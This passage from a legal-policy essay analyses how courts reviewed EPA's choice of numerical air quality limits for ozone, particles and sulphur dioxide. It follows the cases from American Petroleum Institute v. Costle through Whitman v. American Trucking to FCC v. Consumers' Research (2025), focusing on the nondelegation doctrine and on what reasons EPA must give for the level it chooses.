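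None of these reasons leads specifically to 0.12 ppm. In 1978 EPA had proposed 0.10, a third below the bottom of its range of 0.15 to 0.25. After scientists disputed its reading of the animal and low-level studies, it decided that those studies did not justify "as wide a margin" and moved to 0.12, a fifth below the bottom of the range. Its expert panel had started from the same range and recommended keeping the limit at 0.08. Even the margin of a fifth was doubtful, because many of the instruments in the volunteer studies probably read too high. In one important experiment, most of the volunteers, who were exercising hard, felt some discomfort at a recorded 0.15 ppm, and EPA acknowledged that the true level might have been as low as 0.12.

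EPA's rejection of a zero limit is also hard to reconcile with the bar on considering cost. The agency said that cost could play no part in its decision, but in the same paragraph it rejected zero partly because controlling ozone to very low levels would have a "significant impact on economic and social activities".

### Too strict, too lax and impossible to meet

The new limit drew challenges from both sides. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade group, said that nobody had proved harm below 0.25 ppm and that EPA should have considered whether the limit was attainable and worth its cost. The city of Houston said natural ozone and other local conditions made the limit impossible to meet there. NRDC said the margin was too small to protect sensitive people.

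The D.C. Circuit rejected all these challenges in *American Petroleum Institute v. Costle* (1981). On cost, the judges followed the court's decision on the lead standard. They extended the same reasoning to Houston, holding that attainability is not relevant to setting a national standard and that EPA need not adjust the standard to each region. They also upheld EPA's refusal to add the institute's late evidence on hydrocarbons from vegetation to the docket, because it concerned only whether places could meet the limit. A standard could therefore be lawful even if some cities had no way of meeting it, although Congress had allowed extra time in some cases.

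The court rejected the institute's and NRDC's claims for much the same reason. The institute's claim failed because several studies supported a finding of harm between 0.15 and 0.25 ppm. NRDC had relied only on the studies that favoured a stricter limit, but the Administrator had to consider all of them. He could "err" on the side of overprotection but could not engage in "sheer guesswork". The court would accept his margin as long as he acknowledged the uncertainty and reasoned from the evidence. It is hard to see how either side could have won under this test unless EPA had ignored important evidence or failed to explain its decision.

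### Particles: choosing a point on a continuum

The next major challenge concerned particles. In 1987 EPA replaced its old standard for suspended dust with limits on particles up to 10 micrometres across (PM10), which include the fine particles it later regulated separately. The new limits were 150 µg/m³ over 24 hours and 50 µg/m³ over a year. The American Iron and Steel Institute, another trade group, called both needlessly strict.

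EPA's staff had suggested a daily limit between 140 and 250 µg/m³. The data showed no clear threshold, so the Administrator had to pick a point on a continuum of effects. At the upper end, scientists agreed that pollution in London's historical smogs had killed people at 500 to 1,000 µg/m³ on an older British scale. Newer analyses of the same deaths suggested a risk at much lower levels. In early results from the Six Cities project, children's lungs worked slightly less well for two to three weeks after peaks of 140 to 250 µg/m³. Dutch researchers saw similar effects at 200 to 250, but none two days after a peak of about 125. EPA chose 150, near the bottom of the range, because the possible harm included early death.

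The evidence for the annual limit was weaker. EPA thought lasting lung damage was likely above 80 to 90 µg/m³ and saw some evidence of it above 60 to 65. One study suggested that children might have more coughs and other symptoms at levels from 40 to 58. EPA set the limit at 50 because the evidence of serious harm below that level was "quite limited and uncertain".

The steel institute replied that the evidence was just as inconclusive at the top of the range. It argued that any reason for rejecting a daily limit of 250 applied equally to 150, and that EPA's calculation was loose enough to "justify" virtually any number. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Administrator, U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1990), the D.C. Circuit answered that several studies had found effects at or below 250, and that the institute was asking the judges to weigh the studies differently. The judges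 accepted that other limits might also have been reasonable. The court's answer is a good reason for allowing EPA to go below 250, but it does not explain why EPA should stop at 150 rather than 180 or 120. The judges did not think the law required such an explanation.

The institute also argued that EPA must first identify a safe level, or at least say how much risk it considered acceptable. The institute relied on the court's 1987 decision on vinyl chloride, a hazardous pollutant regulated under a different section of the Act, which required EPA to decide what was safe before it considered cost. The judges said the purpose of those two steps was to keep cost out of the judgment about safety. EPA may not consider cost at all under section 109, so it could build its caution into a single judgment. The ban on considering cost therefore also relieved EPA of a general duty to state how much risk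 it was accepting.

The judges added that EPA might sometimes have to explain what risk it tolerated, but they excused it from doing so here, partly because the data were so uncertain. This reason is odd because, although uncertainty makes a precise estimate of risk impossible, it also makes the result depend more on the official's attitude to risk, which is then more worth explaining.

The institute also argued that strict limits put people out of work and that unemployment makes them ill. Accepting that argument would have let EPA consider cost as a health effect, but the judges held that EPA may consider only the health effects of the pollutant in the air.

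By 1990, EPA could choose any reasonable point within a range of uncertain effects, provided that it discussed the evidence and gave its reasons. The institute's remark about "virtually any number" came close to an objection to the Act itself, but the institute was criticizing EPA's calculation. The Justice Department described the case as a challenge to "the numerical levels" of the standards. Nobody had yet argued that the Act was at fault because Congress had given EPA no rule for choosing one point over another. EPA stressed in 1999 that the court had reviewed every earlier air quality standard only for arbitrariness. By then, opponents of its 1997 limits for ozone and fine particles had made that argument under the Constitution.

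## Does the statute tell the agency where to stop?

In July 1997 EPA limited ozone to 0.08 ppm, averaged over eight hours, and fine particles to a yearly mean of 15 µg/m³. Trucking companies, other businesses and the states of Michigan, Ohio and West Virginia challenged the limits in the D.C. Circuit. Several small businesses argued that EPA had read the Clean Air Act so loosely that the agency was making law, which is Congress's job.

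Article I of the Constitution gives all legislative power to Congress. Congress may let an agency work out the details of a law, but since 1928 the Supreme Court has required Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This rule is called the nondelegation doctrine. By 1999 the Court had found such a principle missing from only two statutes, both in 1935. The small businesses argued that EPA also lacked one, because its reading of the Act gave it no way to choose among levels of a pollutant that may do harm at any level.

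### "How tall? How heavy?"

Two of the three judges agreed with them in the D.C. Circuit's *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1999). Judge Stephen Williams, who wrote this part of the opinion, accepted the factors EPA considered, which were how severe a health effect is, how certain it is and how many people it affects. Earlier panels had approved all of them. But these factors only rank pollution levels from worse to better, without marking any level as acceptable. Williams compared this to Congress telling EPA to select "big guys" and EPA announcing that it would judge candidates by height and weight, without naming a cut-off.

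An agency that picks any level above zero for a pollutant without a threshold, Williams reasoned, "must explain the degree of imperfection permitted".

The law review article *Run Over by American Trucking Part I* (Oren, 1999) reports EPA's estimates for two possible ozone limits. At 0.09 ppm, 41,000 children who spend time outdoors would feel moderate or severe pain when breathing deeply, on 220,000 occasions a year. At 0.08 ppm, the figures fell to 27,000 children and 120,000 occasions. EPA gave this kind of improvement as its reason for choosing 0.08 over 0.09. But its staff's data showed that a limit of 0.07 ppm would bring a comparable improvement, which EPA never denied, so the agency needed some other reason to stop at 0.08.

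### Three reasons for stopping at 0.08

EPA defended stopping at 0.08 ppm mainly by writing that the best-established effects of ozone were "transient and reversible", particularly below that level, while the more serious effects were less certain. Williams took this to mean that less ozone does less harm. Judge David Tatel, who dissented, thought EPA had found a difference in kind, because the effects that scientists were sure of below 0.08 were temporary. Williams seems to have had the better reading of EPA's words. A clear break between temporary and lasting injury would have been a good place for a limit, but "particularly" suggests a gradual change, and Williams pointed out that nothing showed the effects above 0.08 to be permanent.

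EPA also relied on CASAC, whose members agreed that the limit should not go below 0.08. Tatel gave this great weight. The committee included physicians, epidemiologists and toxicologists from leading universities, and he thought their review gave EPA's choice an objective justification. Williams replied that the committee had offered no specific reasons, and that whether EPA was using lawfully delegated power was not a scientific question.

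Oren criticised much of the decision but agreed with Williams here, because deciding whom to protect, and from which effects, is an ethical choice. CASAC had told EPA that no "bright line" made any of the proposed ozone limits significantly more protective than the others. EPA's leaders were unsure what kind of decision they were making. Oren quotes Carol Browner, then the Administrator, who said when announcing the proposals in December 1996 that "the real question is one of judgment". Three months later she defended them by saying, "I think it is a question of science."

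The third reason concerned natural ozone. Plants and other natural sources emit some of the chemicals that form ozone, and EPA said a limit of 0.07 ppm would be "closer to peak background levels" and might penalise some areas for pollution that nobody had caused. Williams answered that 0.08 was also closer to those levels than 0.09. Tatel cited measurements of peak natural levels, which ranged from 0.042 ppm in Olympic National Park to 0.075 ppm in Ouachita National Forest, so natural ozone alone could exceed a limit of 0.07 but not one of 0.08.

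This was the most promising of the three reasons, because it did not depend on how much harm is too much. Williams conceded that the Act might well rule out any standard that some areas could meet only by "extracting chemicals from nature", but he faulted EPA for never openly adopting that rule. Oren objected that EPA claimed to be deciding on health alone, and natural ozone can still do harm. The rule would also be little help with fine particles, because people in the cleanest parts of the United States and Canada breathe less than 3 µg/m³, so natural levels could not explain a limit of 15 µg/m³.

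### Between zero and the London fog

Williams argued that EPA's reasons could support almost any limit. To justify making a standard stricter, EPA had said that harm at a given level was "possible, but not certain". For a pollutant without a threshold, harm is possible but not certain at every level above zero, so the same reason could justify a limit of zero. To justify going no lower, EPA had said that serious effects became less certain as pollution fell. An official could have given the same reason for refusing to go below the levels of London's "Killer Fog" of 1952, when particles reached as much as 2,500 µg/m³ and about 4,000 more people than usual died in a week. Williams concluded that EPA had left itself free to pick "any point between zero and a hair below" the concentrations in that fog.

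The claim about zero is hard to fault, but the claim about London, though right about the form of EPA's reasons, exaggerates what EPA could do with them. An Administrator who proposed a limit of 2,000 µg/m³ would have to explain away many studies that had found deaths at far lower levels. A court could strike that limit down as contrary to the evidence without relying on the Constitution. The objection is stronger between the extremes, where several neighbouring limits fit the evidence and EPA's reasons give no basis for choosing among them.

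EPA replied that the D.C. Circuit had let the agency make a "policy judgment" within such a range when the court reviewed the lead, ozone and particle standards. Williams accepted those decisions but said that nobody in the earlier cases had raised the constitutional objection, so the judges had no occasion to ask EPA for a principle. Oren thought this answer was convenient because it spared the panel from explaining why it was rejecting reasons much like those the court had accepted before.

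### What principle would have been enough?

The panel left the Act in force and returned the limits to EPA, inviting the agency to "extract a determinate standard on its own". The ozone limit stayed in place in the meantime. Williams admitted that this would not return the basic choice to Congress, which is one purpose of the doctrine. But an agency bound by its own rule would be less likely to act arbitrarily, and a court could check its work.

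He then considered what the rule might be. Under the court's precedents, EPA could not weigh costs against benefits. A policy of zero risk would be definite enough, but no party seemed to want it. He also doubted that even abolishing industry would achieve it, since almost all burning produces particles. He suggested that EPA develop something like "a generic unit of harm" that combined the number of people affected, the severity of the effect and its probability.

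Williams's model was Oregon's health plan for the poor. Oregon ranked medical treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. Federal officials twice made the state revise the ranking because they thought it undervalued the lives of disabled people, but Williams believed EPA could avoid that problem by giving proper weight to disabled people's own views.

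A unit of harm would solve less than he hoped. Suppose EPA counted a painful breath as one unit and a death as many thousands, and found that ozone limits of 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07 allowed 500,000, 400,000 and 300,000 units a year. It could then compare very different illnesses on one scale, but it would still have to decide how many units were too many. Oregon's legislators decided which treatments the state would pay for, but EPA has no budget that would set a cutoff, and it may not consider cost. Oren also saw practical problems. Oregon was ranking treatments for people who were already ill, whereas EPA would have to allow for the chance of an illness and the number of people exposed. He added that political pressure and administrative judgment had shaped Oregon's decisions more than the formula had.

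The court had once accepted a much looser principle under the doctrine, which Oren called "more bark than bite". In 1991 Williams wrote an opinion returning a rule on machinery to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) because the agency's reading of its statute gave it nearly unlimited choice. OSHA responded that once it found a significant risk, it would provide "a high degree of worker protection". In 1994 Williams wrote the opinion that accepted this answer and upheld the rule.

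Tatel cited the 1994 decision against his colleagues. He argued that if "a high degree" of protection was definite enough, so was a standard "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety, because it gave EPA the same instruction. The majority replied that OSHA had limited itself to rules between the strictest feasible one and a "moderate" departure from it. That range was narrower than EPA's, but "moderate" does not specify a cut-off either.

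### Tatel's case that the Act was clear enough

Tatel accused the majority of ignoring half a century of Supreme Court decisions that had let agencies license broadcasters in the "public interest", fix "fair and equitable" prices and recover "excessive profits" from military contractors. He thought section 109 confined EPA more tightly than any of these laws. EPA must set standards that are "requisite" to protect health, whether or not an official finds them reasonable or appropriate, and must base them on the latest science. A federal appeals court in Boston had rejected a similar challenge to the same words in 1974, although Williams noted that the dispute there was about a plan to meet the standards, not the standards themselves.

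Tatel also thought the record showed a disciplined process. EPA had used guidelines from the American Thoracic Society, a medical association, to decide which effects were serious enough to count. It had stayed within the ranges that CASAC recommended. For fine particles, it had set the limit at 15 µg/m³, just below the lowest average pollution level in the studies that found significant harm. Those averages ran from about 16 to 21. Its staff had explained that estimates of risk are most reliable near a study's average. This reasoning did not persuade Williams, because EPA had not said how much uncertainty was too much. The average does give EPA a number it can look up, but harm may not become tolerable at the level where the evidence is firmest.

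Tatel added that if EPA had chosen the wrong studies or misread them, its limits might be arbitrary and capricious, but that error would not make the delegation unconstitutional. He also saw less danger in this delegation than in OSHA's, because state governments, which answer to voters, decide which businesses must cut emissions. Opponents could also turn to Congress, where members had already introduced bills to suspend the limits.

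Oren similarly argued that the majority never identified a reading of the statute that violated the Constitution, but instead criticised EPA's explanation, as judges do in ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review. He guessed that the panel used the Constitution as a "bigger hammer" after an earlier ruling on sulphur dioxide had failed to get EPA's attention.

Other lawyers defended the decision. Gellhorn (2001), in *The Proper Role of the Nondelegation Doctrine*, wrote that EPA, not the panel, had "radically misread" the Supreme Court's cases, and that the panel had followed clear precedent. The Federalist Society, a group of conservative and libertarian lawyers, published *The Recent Controversy Over the Non Delegation Doctrine*, which also found the ruling consistent with precedent. It pointed out that the idea of making agencies write their own limits came from Kenneth Culp Davis, a liberal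 scholar of administrative law.

### EPA offers a principle too late

EPA asked the panel to reconsider, and its lawyers now offered the principle that the Act required standards "neither more nor less stringent than necessary" to protect public health. They also offered a more specific rule for each pollutant. For particles, EPA would rely only on findings that met the 95% confidence level, the usual statistical test for ruling out chance. For ozone, it would not base a standard on effects that were adverse but transient.

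The D.C. Circuit panel answered in October 1999 in *Am. Trucking Ass'n. v. U.S. Envtl. Protection Agency* (1999). It refused to change its ruling on delegation, and Tatel again dissented. In its earlier briefs, EPA had assured the judges that the Act contained an intelligible principle but had not told them what it was. EPA had mentioned both specific rules when it set the limits, but it had never treated them as binding and could have ignored them next time. The panel expressed "no opinion" on whether the new principle was good enough, and would decide only after EPA itself had used the principle to set a standard.

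The specific rules would have confined EPA more than the general one. If EPA could act only on findings at the 95% confidence level, or only on lasting effects, outsiders could apply the same test. But both rules would have reduced protection. Whether a study finds an effect at the 95% level depends partly on its size, so a real danger to a small group could easily fail the test. Counting only well-established findings would also leave out the undiscovered hazards that the margin of safety is meant to cover.

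EPA also asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, but the court refused. Five judges dissented from the refusal, and Judge Laurence Silberman wrote his own opinion. The government then took the case to the Supreme Court.

### The Supreme Court reverses

In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), no Supreme Court justice voted to uphold the panel's constitutional ruling. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the main opinion, first addressed whether the statute let the agency consider cost, because a court has to know what power a statute grants before it can ask whether Congress could grant it.

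The companies revived the steel institute's argument that strict rules make people ill by putting them out of work. Scalia accepted that this could happen, but wrote that Congress had known about it and had dealt with it elsewhere in the Act, for example by letting EPA waive deadlines for plants whose operation was essential to public health. He found it implausible that Congress would grant a power over the whole economy through words as modest as "adequate margin" and "requisite", since Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes". Proof that EPA was secretly considering cost, he wrote, would be a reason to cancel the standard, not to change the law.

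In the same passage, Scalia wrote that EPA must identify "the maximum airborne concentration of a pollutant that the public health can tolerate", lower that concentration to provide an adequate margin, and set the standard there. Toxicologists use the same method, which assumes that a tolerable maximum exists. The D.C. Circuit had long allowed EPA to set standards without separate steps for finding the maximum and subtracting a margin. Scalia did not explain how an official should find the tolerable maximum when every level may do some harm.

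On delegation, Scalia first rejected the panel's remedy. If Congress had unlawfully delegated its power, EPA could not fix that by promising to use only part of it, because choosing which part would itself be lawmaking. The principle had to come from the statute, and Scalia held that it did. He adopted the government's definition of "requisite" as "sufficient, but not more than necessary", which was close to what EPA's lawyers had told the panel in 1999.

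Scalia agreed that Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. Congress need not tell EPA how to define "country elevators", the rural grain stores exempt from one regulation, but it must give "substantial guidance" on standards that affect the whole national economy. Even for such standards, the Court had never demanded a "determinate criterion" for how much harm is too much. It had upheld a law that let the Attorney General restrict a drug when "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety", although Congress had not defined how imminent or how serious the hazard must be. That ozone and particles do harm at any concentration, and so force EPA to make "judgments of degree", was therefore "not conclusive".

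### Breyer, Stevens and Thomas

Justice Stephen Breyer agreed that EPA may not consider cost, but he relied more on the Act's history. Its sponsors had wanted to force industry to invent cleaner technology, and the cost of technology that does not yet exist is very hard to estimate. Carmakers had warned of ruin in 1970 and then met much of the requirement with the catalytic converter.

Breyer also tried to explain why the Act does not require standards of zero. He argued that the meaning of "safe" depends on context and does not require the absence of all risk. People call football equipment safe at a level of risk that would make drinking water unsafe. An Administrator could therefore consider "the public's ordinary tolerance of the particular health risk" and ignore risks that were trivial in context. She could also compare one health risk with another. Ground-level ozone may screen out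 some of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts, and the D.C. Circuit had told EPA to take that into account. Breyer added that a standard so strict that it returned the country to the Stone Age would not protect health, because preindustrial society "was not a very healthy society".

Of the judges who wrote in the case, Breyer came closest to naming a basis for deciding where to stop, which was the public's tolerance for risk. An official could try to measure that tolerance through surveys or by looking at the risks people accept elsewhere. But people accept the dangers of football partly because they enjoy the game, and those of driving because they need to get to work. Their tolerance depends on what they would have to give up to avoid the risk, and for clean air that is largely a matter of cost. It is hard to see how an official could consult public tolerance without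 bringing cost back into the decision.

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice David Souter, thought the Court should stop pretending that EPA was not making law. He reasoned that everyone would call the ozone limit legislation if Congress had written it, and that it was still legislation when an agency set it. He would have held that Congress may delegate legislative power as long as it provides a sufficiently intelligible principle, as it had here.

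Justice Clarence Thomas joined the main opinion but doubted the "intelligible principle" test. That phrase does not appear in the Constitution. He wrote that a principle might be intelligible and the decision still be too important for anyone but Congress to make. No party had asked the Court to reconsider its approach, but he said he would be willing to do so in a future case.

### Necessary for what?

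The Court's definition of "requisite" determines a limit only after EPA has decided how many deaths to accept. In the invented region of a million people used earlier, each µg/m³ of fine particles causes 56 deaths a year, so a limit of 9 µg/m³ leaves 504 of these deaths and a limit of 6 leaves 336. An official who would accept up to 504 deaths must choose 9, because 10 would be too lax and 8 stricter than necessary. An official who would accept only 336 must choose 6 for the same reason, and both choices satisfy the definition.

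*Whitman* therefore left open Williams's question of how much is too much, and held that the Constitution does not require Congress to answer it. Scalia neither disputed that the Act lacks a cut-off nor supplied one. William Kelley, in an article on Scalia's two major delegation opinions, reads *Whitman* as accepting that Congress may leave an agency "raw exercises of discretion" among a range of possibilities.

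There is a good case for leaving the matter there, because the nondelegation doctrine is about who may decide, and Congress did decide that health counts and cost does not, and that an expert official should make the final judgment based on the science. Oren thought a clear decision rule might be a "will-of-the-wisp", since some legal decisions are too complex to reduce to a formula. The doctrine's defenders had not produced a workable rule either. Williams's best suggestion, the unit of harm, would have needed its own cut-off.

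But the comparison with other vague laws is weaker than Scalia made it sound. A vague phrase can take its meaning from settled practice. The D.C. Circuit noted in its October 1999 opinion that the Supreme Court had upheld a loosely worded law on appointing conservators for savings and loan associations because banking already had "well defined practices" for doing so. An official who must recover "excessive profits" can look at what other firms earn. EPA has no settled practice to draw on when deciding how many asthma attacks or early deaths the country should accept from its air.

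The definition does have some practical use, because it makes EPA justify its standard against both stricter and looser ones. Before *Whitman*, Sunstein's *Is the Clean Air Act Unconstitutional?* (1999) defended the Act on the ground that it sets both floors and ceilings on what EPA may do. Sunstein also proposed that EPA compare each standard it chooses with at least two alternatives, one stricter and one less strict. In 1997 that would have forced the agency to compare the gains from moving to 0.07 ppm with those from moving to 0.08, and to explain why the gains at 0.08 were worth having and those at 0.07 were not. EPA might have struggled to do this without mentioning cost, but everyone would have seen the judgment it was making.

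After 2001, the argument moved to administrative law, where Sunstein's proposal belongs. In *Disciplining Delegation After "Whitman v. American Trucking Ass'ns"*, Bressman asked whether judges should use the Constitution or administrative law to make agencies supply the standards that Congress leaves out. She chose administrative law, relying on Justice Louis Brandeis's rule that courts should not decide constitutional questions unless they have to. The Supreme Court had already sent the companies' remaining objections back to the D.C. Circuit, which upheld both limits in 2002 under ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review.

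### The nondelegation doctrine after 2025

Twenty-four years after *Whitman*, the Supreme Court returned to the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). The case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecommunications companies pay into the fund, and for the first quarter of 2022 it set the charge at 25.2% of their relevant revenue. The statute sets no figure and requires only that contributions be "sufficient" to support the programme.

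The Court upheld the law by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that "sufficient" sets a ceiling as well as a floor, and cited *Whitman*'s similar reading of "requisite". Someone told to order enough food for five people would not be following instructions if he ordered 500 pizzas.

Kagan also asked, "Sufficient for what?" She reasoned that a ceiling of sufficiency would "do no serious work" if the FCC could make the programme as large as it liked. She found enough guidance in the rest of the statute, which names the people the programme serves and limits subsidies to services that are essential, affordable and already in most homes.

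The same question is much harder to answer for ozone and fine particles. Most people know roughly how much five guests will eat, and the FCC can estimate what a monthly discount on phone bills will cost. The Clean Air Act aims to protect public health, but each further reduction in these pollutants may protect it a little more, so the aim alone never shows that EPA has done enough. Kagan nonetheless listed the Act, without criticism, among the laws in which the Court had found an intelligible principle.

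Consumers' Research, the non-profit group that challenged the fund, had instead asked for a rule requiring Congress to write a numerical cap or rate into any law that raises revenue. Kagan replied that under such a rule, a law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would pass, while one with strict limits expressed in words would fail. Numbers would not necessarily guide EPA either. If the Act told EPA to keep ozone somewhere between 0.04 and 0.12 ppm, the agency would still have no reason to choose one point in that range over another.

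Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, argued that other rules now address some of the concerns people once wanted the nondelegation doctrine to address. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, as the D.C. Circuit had expected to do in 1999 if EPA found a reasonable principle in the Act. They also presume that an agency may not decide a question of great political or economic importance unless Congress clearly says it can. Neither rule does much to settle where EPA should stop. A court can interpret "requisite" for itself and still not learn how many deaths are too many, and Congress plainly told EPA to set air quality standards.

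Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Thomas and Justice Samuel Alito. Much of his opinion concerned taxes, which he thought only Congress may set, so it does not show how he would vote on an air quality standard. But he also questioned the intelligible-principle test itself and, according to SCOTUSblog, called for the justices to look to "other guides" in future cases. Only Thomas had raised similar doubts in *Whitman*.

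Clark and Farah (2025) reported that day in *Supreme Court declines to further sap agencies' authority* that the decision relieved environmental groups. Anyone challenging section 109 as unconstitutional would now have to persuade the Court to abandon *Whitman*, which six justices had just relied on. Opponents of a particular limit have a better chance arguing that EPA explained its number badly.

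## What must the agency show for its chosen number to be upheld?

*Whitman* left the ordinary objections to the 1997 limits undecided. The trucking companies and their allies still thought EPA had chosen its numbers for ozone and fine particles without good reason, while environmental groups thought the daily limit for fine particles was too weak. The D.C. Circuit rejected all these claims in *American Trucking Associations v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2002). Tatel, who had dissented in 1999, wrote the opinion. Williams, who had written the 1999 majority opinion, sat on the panel and did not dissent.

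### A different question from 1999

The companies first argued that the 1999 panel had already decided the issue in their favor. That panel had written that EPA's reasons showed only that more pollution does more harm, without showing that any particular level was "requisite" to protect health. The companies thought this criticism still bound the judges because EPA had never asked the Supreme Court to review it.

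Tatel replied that the panel had asked in 1999 whether the Act gave EPA too much freedom, and that the judges now had to decide whether EPA had used its freedom reasonably. A judge can believe that Congress left an agency too much choice and still find the agency's choice sensible. Williams had drawn this distinction when he accepted the earlier decisions on lead, ozone and particles. The result is still a little awkward, because he had once complained that EPA's reasons would fit almost any limit from zero up to London's fog, and the court now accepted much the same reasons.

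### What counts as finding a safe level

The companies also said that EPA had applied no legal standard, because it had denied having to determine a "safe level" of fine particles. Without a safe level, they argued, EPA could not know that 15 µg/m³ was neither stricter nor looser than necessary.

Tatel thought EPA had refused only to find a safe level first and then subtract a margin from it. He wrote that EPA must have reached a conclusion about what was safe, because it had set the standards. This reasoning is close to circular, since it treats the standards as proof that EPA made the judgment that is supposed to justify them.

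His argument from uncertainty is better. If EPA had to identify a perfectly safe level, rely on specific estimates of risk or say in advance how much evidence was enough, it could not regulate a pollutant until it understood every danger. Congress asked for a margin of safety because it did not want EPA to wait that long. The court therefore requires EPA only to describe "qualitatively" the standard it is applying. For fine particles, EPA had said it was aiming somewhat below the levels where the evidence was "most consistent and coherent".

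But uncertainty, which had also excused EPA in 1990, is a better reason for not measuring a risk precisely than for not saying how much of it is acceptable. EPA had similar doubts about lead and still set a target of protecting 99.5% of young children.

### Why the particle limits survived

In 1996 EPA asked for comments on annual limits for fine particles from 12 to 20 µg/m³. It called 12 "maximally precautionary" and said 20 would suit someone who thought nobody had shown harm from these particles at levels the old standards allowed. After receiving more than 50,000 comments, it chose 15, just below the average pollution levels in the studies with statistically significant results.

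That choice depended heavily on which studies EPA counted. In studies whose results narrowly missed statistical significance, the averages ran from 11 to 30 µg/m³. Applying the same method to those studies would have produced a limit below 11. EPA gave them less weight. The judges did not ask why a conventional test for ruling out chance should also determine how much protection people get. They accepted that the evidence did not "necessitate" a limit of 15 but saw no basis for calling that limit unreasonable.

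The companies suggested that weather, indoor pollution or other pollutants might explain the deaths. EPA answered that particles had consistent effects in places with very different levels of other pollutants, and the judges deferred to EPA. The judges also refused to make EPA obtain and publish the raw data behind every study it used. EPA had relied on the published research, and it said that having to reanalyse all the data would prevent it from using much relevant science.

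Environmental groups attacked the daily limit of 65 µg/m³, the weakest of the three levels EPA had evaluated. The limit applied to the 98th percentile of daily readings, which left about seven days a year uncontrolled. EPA replied that in every city where researchers had linked short-term exposure to illness, the annual average was above the new annual limit of 15 µg/m³. Nobody therefore knew how dangerous a high-pollution day would be in a city that met that limit.

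EPA's risk model predicted that a stricter daily limit would save lives in some cities. But EPA staff had assumed that states would respond by cutting pollution every day of the year, so the predicted benefit came from a lower annual average. The judges accepted this explanation, at least until data arrived from cities that had become cleaner.

Tatel then noticed a problem that nobody had raised. If EPA had no evidence that peaks added to the risk once a city met the annual limit, it was unclear why it needed a daily limit at all. He called EPA's position "incongruous" but found an answer in the record himself. He reasoned that a daily limit guards against deadly episodes like London's, but that these are unlikely where the annual average is low. States can handle a few freak days with emergency plans and should not have to design their programmes around unusual weather. This makes sense,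 but it does not explain why EPA should exempt seven days rather than four or ten. Tatel wrote that the court had no basis to question the number.

### Stopping where the experiments stop

For ozone, the judges conceded that the companies' criticisms of EPA's three reasons for choosing 0.08 ppm had "some force". They were more impressed that nobody had tested volunteers below that concentration. At 0.08, people who exercised moderately for several hours coughed, felt pain when they breathed in and had weaker lungs, and some sensitive people reacted badly enough for EPA to call the effect adverse. EPA also estimated that many more children would have these effects under a limit of 0.09. The judges concluded that the data supported a limit below 0.09 but did "not yet justify" one below 0.08.

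CASAC's advice also helped EPA's case. Of the ten panel members who gave an opinion, eight favoured 0.08 or higher. The other two endorsed EPA's range of 0.07 to 0.09 and called the choice within it a policy decision.

If EPA sets the limit at the lowest concentration researchers have tested, outsiders can at least check that choice. But that concentration depends on what researchers happened to test, and the lack of experiments at 0.07 is no evidence that 0.07 is harmless. EPA also set the limit at a concentration that had already harmed some volunteers, which leaves little room for a margin of safety. And this reason for stopping at 0.08 would no longer hold if an experiment found harm at a lower concentration.

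### The working test

Taken together, the court's decisions require EPA to do five things when it sets a standard:

- consider the factors that bear on health, including the risks to sensitive groups, and leave out those that Congress excluded, such as cost;
- describe the evidence fairly, including the studies that point the other way;
- give reasons for rejecting the nearby limits that its advisers, its staff or the public seriously proposed, though not every number in between;
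- explain any important departure from CASAC's advice;
- explain any change from its own earlier position.

EPA must give these reasons when it makes the decision. In a later case, the judges refused to consider an argument about daily and annual limits because EPA's lawyers first made it in a brief. Tatel's opinion upholding the daily limit in 2002 is hard to reconcile with that rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Cert. Petition Chamber v. EPA* similarly objects that the court's 2026 fine-particle decision relied on a part of the Act that EPA had not invoked.

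Courts have to hold agencies to account for their use of science without becoming "amateur policymakers", as Fisher, Pascual and Wagner observe in *Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies* (2015). The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted?* (2025) says that courts no longer defer to agencies on the meaning of statutes but remain particularly deferential on scientific and technical questions.

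The D.C. Circuit insisted in 2026 that its requirements were "not toothless". Two of its earlier decisions, from 1998 and 2009, bear this out.

### Asthma and five-minute bursts

Power stations, refineries and some factories occasionally release bursts of sulphur dioxide that reach 0.50 ppm or more for at least five minutes. People with asthma may start to wheeze if they are breathing hard, for example after climbing several flights of stairs or running for a bus. EPA limited the daily and yearly averages, but a burst barely affects either. Five minutes at 0.60 ppm adds about 0.002 ppm to the day's average, and the daily limit was 0.14 ppm. In 1996, after two lawsuits to force a decision, EPA declined to add a five-minute limit.

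EPA's own findings made this decision hard to explain. It estimated that 68,000 to 166,000 people with asthma were exposed to a burst while breathing heavily, with 180,000 to 395,000 exposures a year, or more than two each on average. At 0.60 ppm, at least a quarter of those exposed would have a reaction clearly outside the normal daily variation in their breathing, perhaps bad enough to need medication or a doctor. A quarter of EPA's estimate is 17,000 to 41,500 people, although industry studies suggested that EPA had overestimated exposure from some sources.

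Doctors disagreed about whether a single episode counted as harm, and EPA left the dispute unresolved. It accepted that repeated episodes were "significant from a public health standpoint", but concluded that the bursts were not a public health problem that called for a national limit, because they were "localized, infrequent and site-specific".

The American Lung Association and the Environmental Defense Fund challenged the decision. In *American Lung Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1998), Tatel wrote that EPA had failed to connect its findings to its conclusion. He noted that all pollution is local in some sense, and that at least six communities had repeated peaks above 0.60 ppm. EPA had not explained why hundreds of thousands of exposures were too "infrequent" to matter, or why needing medication was not an adverse effect.

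Tatel came close to asking directly when a risk becomes a danger to "public health", which Thompson had doubted judges would ever do. He accepted that EPA might lawfully decide that 41,500 people were too few to justify a national rule, or that three, six or twelve exposures a year were no cause for medical concern. But EPA had to describe the standard it was using. Because people's lives were at stake, he wrote, the agency had "the heaviest of obligations to explain and expose every step of its reasoning".

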